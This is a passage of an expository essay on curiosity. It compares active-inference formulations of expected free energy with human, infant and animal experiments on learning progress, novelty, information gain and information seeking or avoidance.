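In active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, an agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected* free energy. It represents its preferences as a probability distribution, $p^*(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define the expected free energy of an action $a$, looking one step ahead, as

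$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\log q(o \mid a) - \log p^*(o) - \log p(o \mid s)\big]$$

where $q(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to an observation if it takes that action, and $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability it would give if it also knew the hidden state $s$. The averages of the first and last terms add up to minus the expected information gain about $s$, because that gain is the agent's uncertainty about what it will see, less the uncertainty that would remain if it knew $s$. The middle term measures how badly the expected observations fit the agent's preferences.

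The result is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p^*(o)\big]}_{\text{cost in preferences}} - \underbrace{I(O; s \mid a)}_{\text{information gain}}$$

An agent that minimises $G$ therefore seeks both preferred outcomes and information. Grouping the first two terms of the original formula instead splits the same total into "risk", the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, and "ambiguity", the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state.

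In the three-screen example, let $p^*$ assign probability one half to each of 0 and 1, so the agent prefers neither. The hidden state is the frequency of 1s on the screen.

| Screen | Cost in preferences (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.279 | 0.721 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers B, but less strongly as it learns. In the full theory, an agent without habits chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$, where $\gamma$ sets how strictly it follows the scores and $G$ is computed with natural logarithms. At the first look, it picks B 38 per cent of the time if $\gamma$ is 1 and 78 per cent if $\gamma$ is 10.

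Even a mild preference can outweigh this curiosity. If the agent's preference distribution gives 1s a probability above about 60 per cent, it returns to screen A, which always shows a 1. The agent's behaviour also depends on the choice of hidden state, as it did for Tinker's robots. If $s$ were the digit about to appear, the agent would end up watching the coin.

### Whether curiosity follows from the principle

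Supporters of active inference often say that its curiosity follows from minimising free energy, whereas engineers have to add a bonus for exploration. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, tested this claim by deriving what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future observations. They call it the free energy of the future:

$$\text{Free energy of the future} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s \mid o) - \log \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

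$$\text{Expected free energy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s \mid a) - \log \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the agent's model with its preferences built in. The formulas differ only in whether the first term uses the agent's belief *after* the observation or *before* it. When Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into parts, information gain has a positive sign. Since the agent minimises the total, this term discourages exploration.

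The free energy of the future is an upper bound on the expected surprisal under $\tilde p$, so minimising it limits that surprisal. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, so minimising it does not. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. They conclude that this curiosity term is there "by construction".

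The three screens show how much the objective matters. In the table, "neutral" means $\tilde p$ contains only the agent's actual predictions for each screen, and "equal" means the agent likes 0s and 1s equally. All values are in bits, for the first look with exact inference.

| What the agent minimises | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future, neutral | 0 | 1 | 1 | A |
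| Free energy of the future, equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Expected free energy, neutral | 0 | 0.721 | 1 | A |
| Expected free energy, equal | 1 | 0.721 | 1 | B |

The first row is ordinary expected surprisal, so minimising it leads back to the dark-room problem. Subtracting information gain makes B more attractive, but not enough for a neutral agent to choose it over A. The agent chooses B only if its objective subtracts information gain and that gain exceeds A's advantage on the rest of the objective, as it does when the agent likes the two digits equally or only slightly prefers 1s.

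Millidge and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it wants. This objective contains the same information-gain term and is simpler to derive. It also rewards the agent for observations that would be unpredictable even if it knew the hidden state, which they count as a further reason to explore. In the three-screen example, this reward brings back the noisy-TV problem. With equal preferences, B and the coin both score 0 at the first look. After B has shown a single 1, its score rises to 0.08 bits, so the agent moves to the coin. The 2013 argument by Schwartenbeck and colleagues has the same weakness. They derived exploration from the divergence between likely and desired outcomes, but when all outcomes are equally desirable, their formula rewards only variety.

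Later statements have not settled where the curiosity term comes from. *Curious Inferences*, a letter whose signatories include all three people who wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, claims that the terms for exploration "arise naturally" from the mathematics. It adds that experiments could distinguish between several versions of the objective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the principle dictates one of them. Sweeney and colleagues call the minimisation of expected free energy "a modeling postulate", comparable to the assumption in decision theory that agents maximise expected utility. They also cite work in statistical physics that derives the formula from a description of random systems interacting with their environment, and conclude that its form is not arbitrary. Even if that derivation is correct, it requires more than the premise that organisms keep surprisal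 low.

On this evidence, curiosity comes from the choice of objective, as it does in the machines with an exploration bonus. Expected free energy could still be a good model of the brain, but the case for it has to come from how people and animals behave, because it does not follow from the need to avoid surprise.

### A cycle of seeking and reducing surprise

Yanagisawa and Honda try to reconcile the free-energy principle with Berlyne's finding that people most enjoy intermediate levels of arousal. If falling free energy feels good, the most enjoyable situation should be surprising enough that free energy can fall. They measure how far it can fall with two divergences between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation. One is Bayesian surprise, or information gain. The other swaps the two distributions and measures how much free energy falls when the agent recognises what caused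 the observation.

In a standard Gaussian model, both divergences increase without limit as the prediction error grows, so the most bizarre observation would always be the best. Yanagisawa and Honda add a small constant, 0.001, to the probability of every observation to represent the random background firing of neurons. The agent then treats a wildly unexpected observation as noise and learns almost nothing from it. As a result, both divergences rise and then fall as surprise increases.

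In every setting Yanagisawa and Honda tried, Bayesian surprise peaked at a higher level of surprise than the other divergence. Between the two peaks, one divergence rises as the other falls. They suggest that inquiry alternates between the two. Diversive curiosity seeks novelty and raises surprise, then specific curiosity looks for an explanation and lowers it. In their calculations, this cycle covers the widest range of prediction errors and offers the most information when the agent's prior beliefs are vague and its observations are precise. They compare this combination to having an open mind and paying close attention.

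The sum of the two gains has a single peak, and an agent that maximised this sum would try to stay there, so the calculations do not show that an agent would alternate. When an agent's predictions already match its preferences, Yanagisawa and Honda also compare it to "an ideal researcher" who acts only out of curiosity. For this agent, expected free energy reduces to ambiguity, which is lowest at A in the three-screen example.

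Yanagisawa and Honda's results for the cycle are all mathematical or numerical, and they say that it still needs empirical validation. They cite experiments that support an earlier model linking free energy to arousal, but they did not test the cycle itself on data from people. They propose simulating agents in specific situations and comparing the agents' behaviour with people's.

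## Which signal people and infants follow when they explore freely

To find out which signal people follow, researchers need a task in which the candidate signals favour different choices. They let people explore, build each signal into a simulated agent, and see which agent assigns the highest probability to people's choices. The best-fitting agent is only the best of those compared, and the main experiments compared different sets.

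### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, used an online guessing game. Players saw a monster, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out at once whether they were right. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest, monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third both mattered. In the fourth, the program picked the favourite food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn. The researchers told players only that a monster's appearance *might* predict its food.

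Ten and colleagues analysed data from 382 adults who played a guessing game. After 15 compulsory guesses on each of four families, players made 250 more and chose which family to guess about each time. Everyone earned one dollar whatever their score. The researchers let 186 players play as they liked and told the other 196 to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end.

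| Family | Share of choices, free play (%) | Share of choices, told to learn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Two features, one relevant | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| Two features, both relevant | 22.2 | 23.2 |
| Random | 23.4 | 36.9 |

The people who were trying hardest to learn spent more than a third of their choices on the unlearnable family. They still did better overall. In this group, 88 of 196 people mastered all three learnable families (at least 13 of 15 guesses right in each), compared with 52 of 186 in the other group.

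To explain the choices, the researchers gave each family a value:

$$U = w_C\,C + w_P\,P$$

$C$ is the share of correct guesses among the player's last 15 with that family. $P$ is learning progress, measured as the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of the same 15 guesses. The weights $w_C$ and $w_P$ differ from player to player, and players are more likely to choose families with a higher value. A model with both terms beat models with only one for 71 per cent of the players told to learn and 74 per cent of the others. On a typical turn, it gave the player's actual choice a probability of about 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for choosing at random.

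Ten and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to learning progress, which is a weaker claim than saying people seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the free-play group and 0.06 in the other, and weights varied widely in both. Many players must have had negative weights, meaning they favoured families where their score was not changing.

The measure of progress is also noisy. The researchers took the absolute value of the change, as Chartouny and colleagues later recommended, and with windows this short, a player who guesses at random shows an average "progress" of about 14 percentage points by chance. The random family therefore always appears to offer some progress, while a family the player has mastered shows none.

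Even so, following progress seems to have helped somewhat. Ten and colleagues compared players who mostly followed progress with players who mostly went wherever their score was low. The progress-followers were less drawn to the random family, and 64 per cent of them mastered all three learnable ones, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The researchers sorted the players by their behaviour afterwards, so this doesn't prove that following progress caused the better learning. Quick learners might simply have behaved differently.

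The comparison also didn't include a model based on information gain. Novelty was hard to test because a family's familiarity in this game is a count of how often the player has already chosen it. Using that count to explain choices is circular. When the researchers added familiarity anyway, the score and progress terms still mattered.

### Progress that does not show in the score

Someone trying to open a combination lock by trial and error fails every time until the last. Until then her success rate is zero, so by the usual measure she makes no learning progress. But if she remembers which combinations she has tried, each failure brings her closer to the right one. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) call this latent learning progress. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, they tested whether people use it to choose their goals.

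The 175 participants, all university students, played alchemists in an online game. On each of 144 turns, they picked one of six potions and tried to make it by adding two or four ingredients in the right order. A flask filled up if the recipe was correct and stayed empty if it wasn't. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes, and a four-ingredient potion had 24. The correct recipe never changed, so participants could permanently rule out any recipe that failed.

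The researchers tracked latent progress through the share of recipes still untried:

$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{recipes possible}}$$

$L$ starts at 1, falls with every new recipe the player tries, and drops to 0 once the player finds the right one. After 18 different failed recipes for a four-ingredient potion, for example, it is 0.25. A low value means the player is close to the solution, so someone attracted by latent progress has a *negative* weight on $L$.

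Every model included the player's success rate with each potion. The competing models added other terms to it:

| Terms in the model | Estimated share of participants it describes best (%) |
|---|---|
| Success rate and latent progress | 63 |
| Success rate, latent progress and shared recipes | 22 |
| Success rate and ordinary learning progress | 12 |
| Success rate and shared recipes | 4 |
| Success rate only | 0 |

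"Shared recipes" refers to a shortcut in the game. One of the four-ingredient potions used the recipes of two simpler potions, one after the other. Players who noticed this could skip most of the search. On average, people needed about 17 attempts to learn that potion, compared with 22 for a similar potion without the shortcut.

According to the winning model, people tended to choose potions that they had mostly failed to make but were close to solving. Many worked on one potion until they could make it, often trying the recipes in a systematic order, before moving to another. By contrast, one group of eight people kept making the same few potions they already knew, so their success rate was excellent until the final test, which required all the potions.

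Ordinary learning progress was at a disadvantage here, since it is zero until the first success and the game was designed to make early successes rare. Information gain would have been a stronger alternative, but Molinaro and colleagues did not include it. If 24 recipes are equally likely, trying one yields an expected 0.25 bits, compared with 0.41 bits when 12 are left and one bit when two are left. An agent seeking information would therefore also stick with the potion closest to a solution. The experiment is good evidence that people track more than their visible score, but it doesn't show whether they are tracking how close they are to a solution or seeking information.

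Persistence is another possible explanation, because a player who keeps choosing the same potion also keeps lowering its $L$. The researchers checked this by adding a term for repeating earlier choices. The term improved the fit but did not change which model performed best.

### Fifty pictures in no order

Unlike these two games, the task in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) required people to find their way around. The 57 participants explored a maze of pictures in search of money. Each picture had three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. The participants did not know how many pictures there were or how they were connected.

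The main route was a chain of six pictures. At each one, one disk led a step closer to the prize and another led to a trap, from which the participant had to start again. The third disk did nothing, except at the fourth picture, where it led to one of 50 other pictures chosen at random. From any of those 50, one disk led back to the fourth picture and the other two led to another random one of the 50. The program made sure that everyone entered this set of 50 by linking it to whichever disk the participant clicked first at the fourth picture.

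The participants knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. They didn't know that, for each person, the end of the chain almost always led to the same prize. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. After the first round, 21 people had found the 2-franc prize and had good reason to look for something better. Another 19 had found the 3-franc prize. The remaining 17 had found the 4-franc prize and had no financial reason to look further.

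The researchers then compared agents that differed only in their intrinsic reward. If $s_t$ is the picture that appears at step $t$, after the agent takes action $a_{t-1}$ at picture $s_{t-1}$, the rewards are

$$\text{novelty} = -\log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

$$\text{surprise} = -\log p_{t-1}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{information gain} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p_{t-1}\,\big\Vert\,p_t\,\big]$$

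In the formula for novelty, $p_{t-1}(s_t)$ is roughly the share of earlier steps on which the agent saw that picture, regardless of how it got there. Surprise is ordinary surprisal. Information gain compares the agent's estimated transition probabilities before and after the step. This measures a change in predictions instead of a change in beliefs about $\theta$, but it too fades as the agent learns.

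Without the random region, all three rewards would lead an agent out of the traps and towards the prize. With it, they lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent has taken 200 steps, half spread evenly over the six pictures of the main route and half over the 50 random ones. It has seen each picture on the route about 17 times and each random picture twice, so another visit gives 3.6 bits of novelty on the route and 6.6 bits in the random region. Clicking a random disk also gives about 5.6 bits of surprise, however often the agent does it, while a disk with a known result gives none. But once the agent has learned that the random pictures are all about equally likely, the information gain is close to zero, so an agent rewarded for information gain leaves the region.

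People did not get bored in this way. From the first half of the first round to the second, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about 14 points. In later rounds, people searched longer when the prize they had found was less valuable (a correlation of about −0.5). The 2-franc group showed no sign of searching less over four further rounds, though the statistical evidence that its search time stayed constant is only moderate. Even some people in the 4-franc group kept going back to the random region.

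The participants knew their way around. When the researchers later asked them to draw the connections, at least three quarters drew each link of the main route correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

The novelty model fit best for most participants and in each of the three prize groups, followed by the information-gain model. Models that sought surprise or had no intrinsic reward did worse. When fitted to other participants' data, the novelty model correctly predicted more than 40 per cent of a person's clicks in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the last, compared with a third for guessing.

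Novelty takes little computation, because it requires only a memory of what has come up before, and it is a sensible guide when someone is looking for a thing they have never seen. These advantages may explain why people use it even when it leads them into noise. A novelty-seeker tries to even out its visits, and since 50 of the 58 pictures before the prizes were in the random region, an agent that visited them all equally would spend 86 per cent of its time there. In an earlier maze without randomness, where following novelty did no harm, the same research group had found that it explained people's exploration best. The 2-franc group, unlike the 4-franc group, had another reason to explore the random region, because they could not rule out that one of the 50 pictures led to a better prize.

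Modirshanechi and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict a common belief that people, unlike machines, are immune to the noisy-TV problem. They point out that their participants brought up a different picture with each click, rather than passively watching static. The agent in Burda and colleagues' maze similarly controlled the TV with a remote. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their participants' clicking to endless scrolling on social media.

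The researchers acknowledge limits to this result. The participants were looking for money, so the result may not apply to exploration without a goal. The researchers regard the models with an intrinsic reward, which have 27 adjustable parameters each, more as summaries of the data than as theories of what happens in people's heads. People in the maze also made no guesses that could be right or wrong, so the experiment had no equivalent of the success rate in the monster game.

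### Staying and switching

Novelty and learning progress can both guide exploration if they influence different decisions. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let adults move freely among environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more learning progress there. When they left, both expected learning progress and the perceptual novelty of the alternatives influenced where they went next.

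Young children show a similar mixture. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The hiding places followed a noisy pattern, and the children could switch characters whenever they liked. They preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. The children who cared more about progress also learned better, although this is a correlation.

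Using progress and novelty for different decisions makes sense, because a learner can measure progress only after trying an activity for a while. Progress can help her decide when to stop, but not whether an untried activity will be any good. For that she needs another clue, and she can see right away whether an activity is new.

### Infants who look away

Infants can't click on the option they want to explore, so researchers measure when they look away. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that Poli's group has used with eight-month-olds since 2020. A shape appears in the middle of a screen, vanishes, and reappears in one of four corners. In some sequences it always goes to the same corner, and in others it does so 80 or 60 per cent of the time. A sequence has up to 15 of these trials and stops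 when the infant looks away for more than a second.

Surprise and information gain also differ here when there is noise, because a late jump to an unusual corner is surprising but the infant learns little from it. In the 2020 study, information gain predicted infants' looking behavior better than surprise or overall predictability did. Infants looked longer when there was more to learn and tended to look away when there was little left.

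De Boer and colleagues tested the intelligence of 60 of these children at three and a half. The infants whose looking had depended more on information gain tended to have higher scores, and the link was clearest among the most curious. The result needs repeating because the researchers departed from their registered plan in three ways, including how they measured looking and the type of statistical model they used. In 93 per cent of the families at least one parent had completed higher education, which also limits how far the result generalises.

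In 2026 Poli and colleagues argued that curiosity helps to build a complex brain. They studied 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). According to the news site Infobae, the infants watched coloured shapes whose positions followed learnable patterns, and looked away when their rate of learning fell below their own average.

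The team then gave a similar rule to recurrent neural networks that were learning 20 tasks. A curious network moved to another task when its learning slowed past a threshold, while less curious networks switched at random. Both kinds mastered all the tasks they trained on, but Infobae reports that the curious networks did better on new tasks because they could recombine what they had learned.

The researchers also gave each network a position in a virtual three-dimensional space and penalised long connections, because long connections in a brain use more resources. The penalty alone did not produce a particularly complex structure, but combined with curiosity it led to densely connected modules with links between them. The number of connections rose and then fell, as the number of synapses does in a growing child. The team compared this curve with typical human development and assigned a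 simulated age of about 20 years to the networks with both features and about 9 to those without the combination.

A simulated age is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on the shape of one curve. As MindBlog cautions, matching a few summary properties of the brain does not show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm. According to Infobae, Modirshanechi, who led the picture-maze study, told New Scientist that networks without curiosity might develop the same features if they trained for much longer. Poli thinks this is unlikely because both kinds of network did about equally well on the basic tasks. The argument is reasonable, but only longer training runs could settle the matter. The reported comparison is also with random switching, so it can't show that a rule based on learning progress works better than one based on novelty.

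In *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) taught new words to infants aged 20 to 23 months. In one condition, an eye-tracker let the infants choose which words to learn about by looking. In the other two, they had no choice. All three groups remembered the words better than chance, but the infants who had chosen did no better than the others.

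This doesn't contradict the looking-time results, because infants may look where there is most to learn without learning more as a result. Choice is valuable when some options are a waste of time, as the random monsters were, but it makes little difference if every word is about equally easy to learn. The null result also fits the network results better than it first appears to, because curiosity helped the networks only on new tasks, not on material they had practised, and Bazhydai and colleagues tested how well infants retained words they had been taught.

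### Why the winning signal changes

The experiments that did compare signals still give three or four different answers. Their tasks differ in ways that could account for this:

| Task | What was random | When people found out how they were doing | Best-fitting signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster families | One family in four | After every guess | Success rate and learning progress |
| Potions | Nothing | After every recipe | Success rate and latent progress |
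| Picture maze | Moves among 50 of the 58 pictures | Only on reaching a prize | Novelty |
| Infants' shapes | Up to 40 per cent of trials | On every trial | Information gain |

The last two columns seem to go together. With monsters, a player has a running record of right and wrong guesses, so she can notice that it is improving. With potions, she has no such record until she succeeds, but she knows that the possible recipes are limited and can cross them off. In the maze, she sees no sign of progress between the start and the prize, and she doesn't know how many pictures there are, so she can't tell how many are left. She can only remember whether she has seen a picture before. On this reading, people follow progress when they can perceive it and otherwise fall back on novelty.

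The planning horizon also favors novelty-seeking. Each monster takes one guess, whereas reaching the prize in the maze takes a series of correct clicks. Over that many clicks, how much each one will teach is hard to compute and easy to get wrong, but a preference for rarely seen pictures still spreads the search out. Whether this shortcut hurts exploration depends on noise. A novelty-seeker eventually runs out of new places in a maze without randomness, but this takes far longer when 50 pictures are shuffled at every click.

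This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. A simple test would add a progress bar to the picture maze. If novelty-seeking is a fallback, people who could see their progress should spend less time among the random pictures.

The two studies also compared different sets of models, so the result favoring learning progress and the result favoring novelty don't come from the same test. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other measures that fade with experience, including learning progress in predictions, but they didn't test the kind of progress in *performance* that Ten and colleagues measured. Ten and colleagues didn't test information gain.

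People may also differ in which signal they follow. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns in its introduction that averaging over people who explore very differently can hide the underlying mechanisms. In the monster game, for example, the average weight on learning progress was close to zero, but some people strongly pursued progress and others avoided it.

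## Feeling, value and questions in human and animal curiosity

The exploration experiments recorded where people went, and a model can fit those choices without accounting for how the players felt. Psychologists who study the feeling of curiosity usually ask people to report it, most often in response to trivia questions. A participant reads a question ("Which is the hottest planet in the solar system?"), rates her curiosity and her confidence that she knows the answer, and then sees the answer.

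### Wanting an answer and liking it

People tend to be most curious when they are moderately confident about an answer. Liquin (2026) cites six studies for this pattern in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*. It fits Loewenstein's information-gap theory, because someone who knows nothing about a subject may not notice a gap in their knowledge, and someone who is sure of the answer has no gap to fill.

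It fits a reward for information less well. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. If the participant has no idea which is right, learning the answer gives her 4.3 bits of information. If she gives one answer a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19, she can expect only 3.1 bits, yet she is likely to be more curious. Her uncertainty about whether her guess is right does peak in the middle, since it is 1 bit at even odds and zero at either extreme. In a 2019 study by Brod and Breitwieser, people became more curious about an answer when they had to predict it first. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, suggest that a guess makes the answer personally relevant, because the person will also find out whether she was right.

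Psychologists disagree about whether curiosity is pleasant. Loewenstein considered it a deprivation, and a brain-imaging study by Jepma and colleagues (2012) supports him. Blurred pictures made people curious and activated regions linked to conflict and arousal. Relieving that curiosity activated regions linked to reward. Others think curiosity is the anticipation of a reward, and cite scans that show activity in reward circuits while people are curious. The scans don't settle this, because these regions are active in many states. Both views also imply reward activity when the answer arrives, since ending an unpleasant state is itself rewarding.

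Erdemli and colleagues try to combine the two views. They borrow a distinction from research on food, between wanting something and liking it once you have it. Curiosity is the wanting. Someone may badly want to know how a fast-food chain makes its burgers and be disgusted to find out. After the answer arrives, the person compares her enjoyment with what she expected, and the difference changes how much she will want to know about similar things in future. Researchers usually measure this difference as

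$$\text{information prediction error} = \text{satisfaction with the answer} - \text{curiosity beforehand}$$

This quantity is the difference between actual and expected pleasure, so despite its name it is not the same as a world model's prediction error. A participant who rates her curiosity at 6 out of 7 and her satisfaction at 3 has an error of −3, no matter how much the answer surprised her.

A reinforcement-learning agent has a rough counterpart for both wanting and liking. Its estimate $V$ of the reward that an action will bring plays the part of wanting, and the reward $L$ that it then receives plays the part of liking. In the standard learning rule, the estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward:

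$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(L - V)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the participant's curiosity about similar questions would fall from 6 to 5.4. After enough disappointing answers, $V$ would nearly equal $L$, so such an agent eventually stops wanting what it does not like. People may learn more slowly. FitzGibbon and colleagues (2021) found that people would give something up to get information that made them feel regret. Erdemli and colleagues expect people to learn from their enjoyment, and say that their model would be wrong if people avoided topics whose answers had pleased them more than expected. No one has yet tested the model as a whole.

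### Paying for news that changes nothing

Animals can't rate their curiosity, so researchers measure what animals choose and what they will give up. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey received a big or a small drink of water, with even odds whichever target it had chosen. Before the drink came, the monkey saw a symbol that showed the drink's size if it had chosen one colour, but was unrelated to the size if it had chosen the other. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always.

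The monkeys might have used the advance notice to prepare for the water, perhaps by tensing their cheek muscles. To control for this, another version of the experiment always showed an informative symbol well before the drink, and the monkeys could choose only whether to learn the size of the drink immediately or a little later. They still preferred to learn it immediately.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected. The cells that responded to a signal that a big drink was coming also fired more when a target indicated that information would follow, and less when it indicated that none would. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information.

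Bussell, Badman and colleagues designed a similar task for mice in *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex* (2023; final version in *Nature Neuroscience*, July 2026). A thirsty mouse pokes its nose into a central port, where a smell directs it to the left or right port or leaves it free to choose. On either side it waits 10 seconds and gets water a quarter of the time. At the information port, one smell means that water is coming and another means that it isn't. The smells at the other port are unrelated to whether water is coming. After five to eight weeks of training, 36 mice chose the information port on 78 per cent of their free choices, and they changed sides when the researchers moved it. In tests with six mice, the researchers estimated that the information was worth 4 to 6 microlitres of water.

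Mice might choose information because an odour that predicts a bad outcome lets them leave the port early. Bussell and colleagues tested this by adding a signal at both ports two seconds before the outcome, so that the mice could leave either port and return in time. Eight mice in this version still chose information 81 per cent of the time. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, human volunteers were also willing to give up 17 per cent of their average expected winnings for useless information, and one monkey was willing to give up 16 per cent of its juice.

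Mouse brains seem to represent the value of information and the value of water separately, at least in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions. Bussell and colleagues used miniature microscopes to record the activity of 1,138 neurons there in seven mice. They found that 19 per cent responded to signals that information was coming and 21 per cent to signals that water was coming, and the two groups overlapped no more than expected by chance. In another version of the task, the central smell could also signal a large or a small drink. A program trained to detect signals of information from the neurons' activity was right 69 per cent of the time, but it could not tell large drinks from small ones. A program trained on the drinks likewise failed on information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*,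 had already found separate codes in monkeys. Since dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to both, the brain may value information and water separately and then use a shared signal to learn from them.

Rewards for learning how the world works do not explain the mice's preference. A trained mouse knows the odds and the smells, so it has little or nothing left to learn about the rules. It is uncertain only about whether water will come *this time*, an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Both ports remove that uncertainty, one straight away and the other after 10 seconds. An agent that adds up its surprisal over the whole trial therefore has no reason to prefer either port.

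The agent's objective must also account for time. If uncertainty is penalised for every second it lasts, the information port reduces the total by 8.1 bit-seconds when the wait is 10 seconds and by 0.8 when it is one second. The mice's preference for information likewise weakened as the wait got shorter, and so did their neurons' response to the promise of information. The model that best fitted their choices scaled the value of information by the delay and used separate prediction errors for information and water, both of the kind in the learning rule above. It fitted about 70 to 80 per cent of choices. But the model assumes that information is rewarding, so it cannot explain why.

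*Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, treats the effect of the delay as some evidence that mice dislike uncertainty. The effect fits another explanation equally well, because a mouse that knows water is coming can savour the prospect, and a longer wait gives it more time to do so. But savouring alone doesn't quite explain the preference for information, because the average expectation is the same at both ports. At the information port a mouse looks forward to a guaranteed drink on a quarter of trials, and at the other port it looks forward to a one-in-four chance of a drink on every trial. Iigaya and colleagues therefore proposed that the surprise of the news intensifies the anticipation. Scalp recordings from people in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* fit both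 this proposal and the idea that information is rewarding in itself.

A better test is whether an animal seeks out bad news. One that dislikes uncertainty should, whereas one that savours good news has no reason to. The answer seems to depend on the species, according to the review *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024). Pigeons don't seem to seek information when only bad outcomes are clearly signalled. Rats prefer information even when no conspicuous signal announces food, and goldfish showed no preference. Pigeons and starlings will choose the informative option even when it is five times less profitable. This may be a foraging habit that helps in the wild but not in the laboratory, since a wild bird that learns early that there is no food can look elsewhere. Ajuwon and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of humanlike curiosity in animals comes from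 the rhesus macaque.

### Facts that people avoid or ignore

Most of these animals were looking for information about their own food or drink. People are curious about a wider range of things, but they are also selective. Erdemli and colleagues remark that "encyclopedias would be addictive" if every gap in knowledge made people curious.

In a 2018 experiment with lotteries, Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot found that people chose to learn the outcome more often when it was likely to be good, and more often chose to remain ignorant when it was likely to be bad. In *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information*, Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues showed that attitudes to information about rewards and about punishments are separable, both in behaviour and in neural activity.

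An agent rewarded only for information will never give up anything to avoid learning a fact, because expected information gain is never negative. At worst, the fact has no value to the agent. The same is true of an agent rewarded for surprisal.

Erdemli and colleagues argue that people become curious about a gap in their knowledge only if they judge it relevant and feel able to cope with what they might learn. If a woman suspects her husband of an affair and feels she could leave him or repair the marriage, she may want to know the truth. If she can't afford a divorce, the same gap may make her anxious, and she will avoid finding out. Feeling able to cope also helps explain why people enjoy true crime and other unpleasant subjects.

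Active inference can reproduce this pattern, because expected free energy already includes preferences. Suppose a man has an even chance of carrying a gene for an untreatable disease, and a perfect test would give him 1 bit of information. His preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.45 to a clear result, 0.10 to a bad result and 0.45 to no result, which is what he gets if he declines the test. Declining has an expected free energy of 1.15 bits. The test's results have an average surprisal of 2.24 bits under his preferences, and subtracting the 1 bit of information leaves 1.24. Declining has the lower expected free energy, so he declines. If he could cope better with bad news, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Declining would then score 1.32 bits and the test 0.82, so he would take it.

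Other theories add the terms more directly. Sharot and Sunstein (2020) proposed that people value information for its usefulness, its effect on their feelings and its contribution to their understanding:

$$\text{value} = w_1\,\text{usefulness} + w_2\,\text{feeling} + w_3\,\text{understanding}$$

The feeling term can be negative, so a person can prefer not to know. But a researcher who can adjust three weights can explain almost any choice afterwards. Sun and Firestone made the same complaint about predictions in the dark-room debate. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one of the terms and seeing whether curiosity changes too. Dubey and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that people became more curious about information when it seemed more useful. Erdemli and colleagues also say that their model would be wrong if people became curious about things that seem irrelevant and hard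 to cope with.

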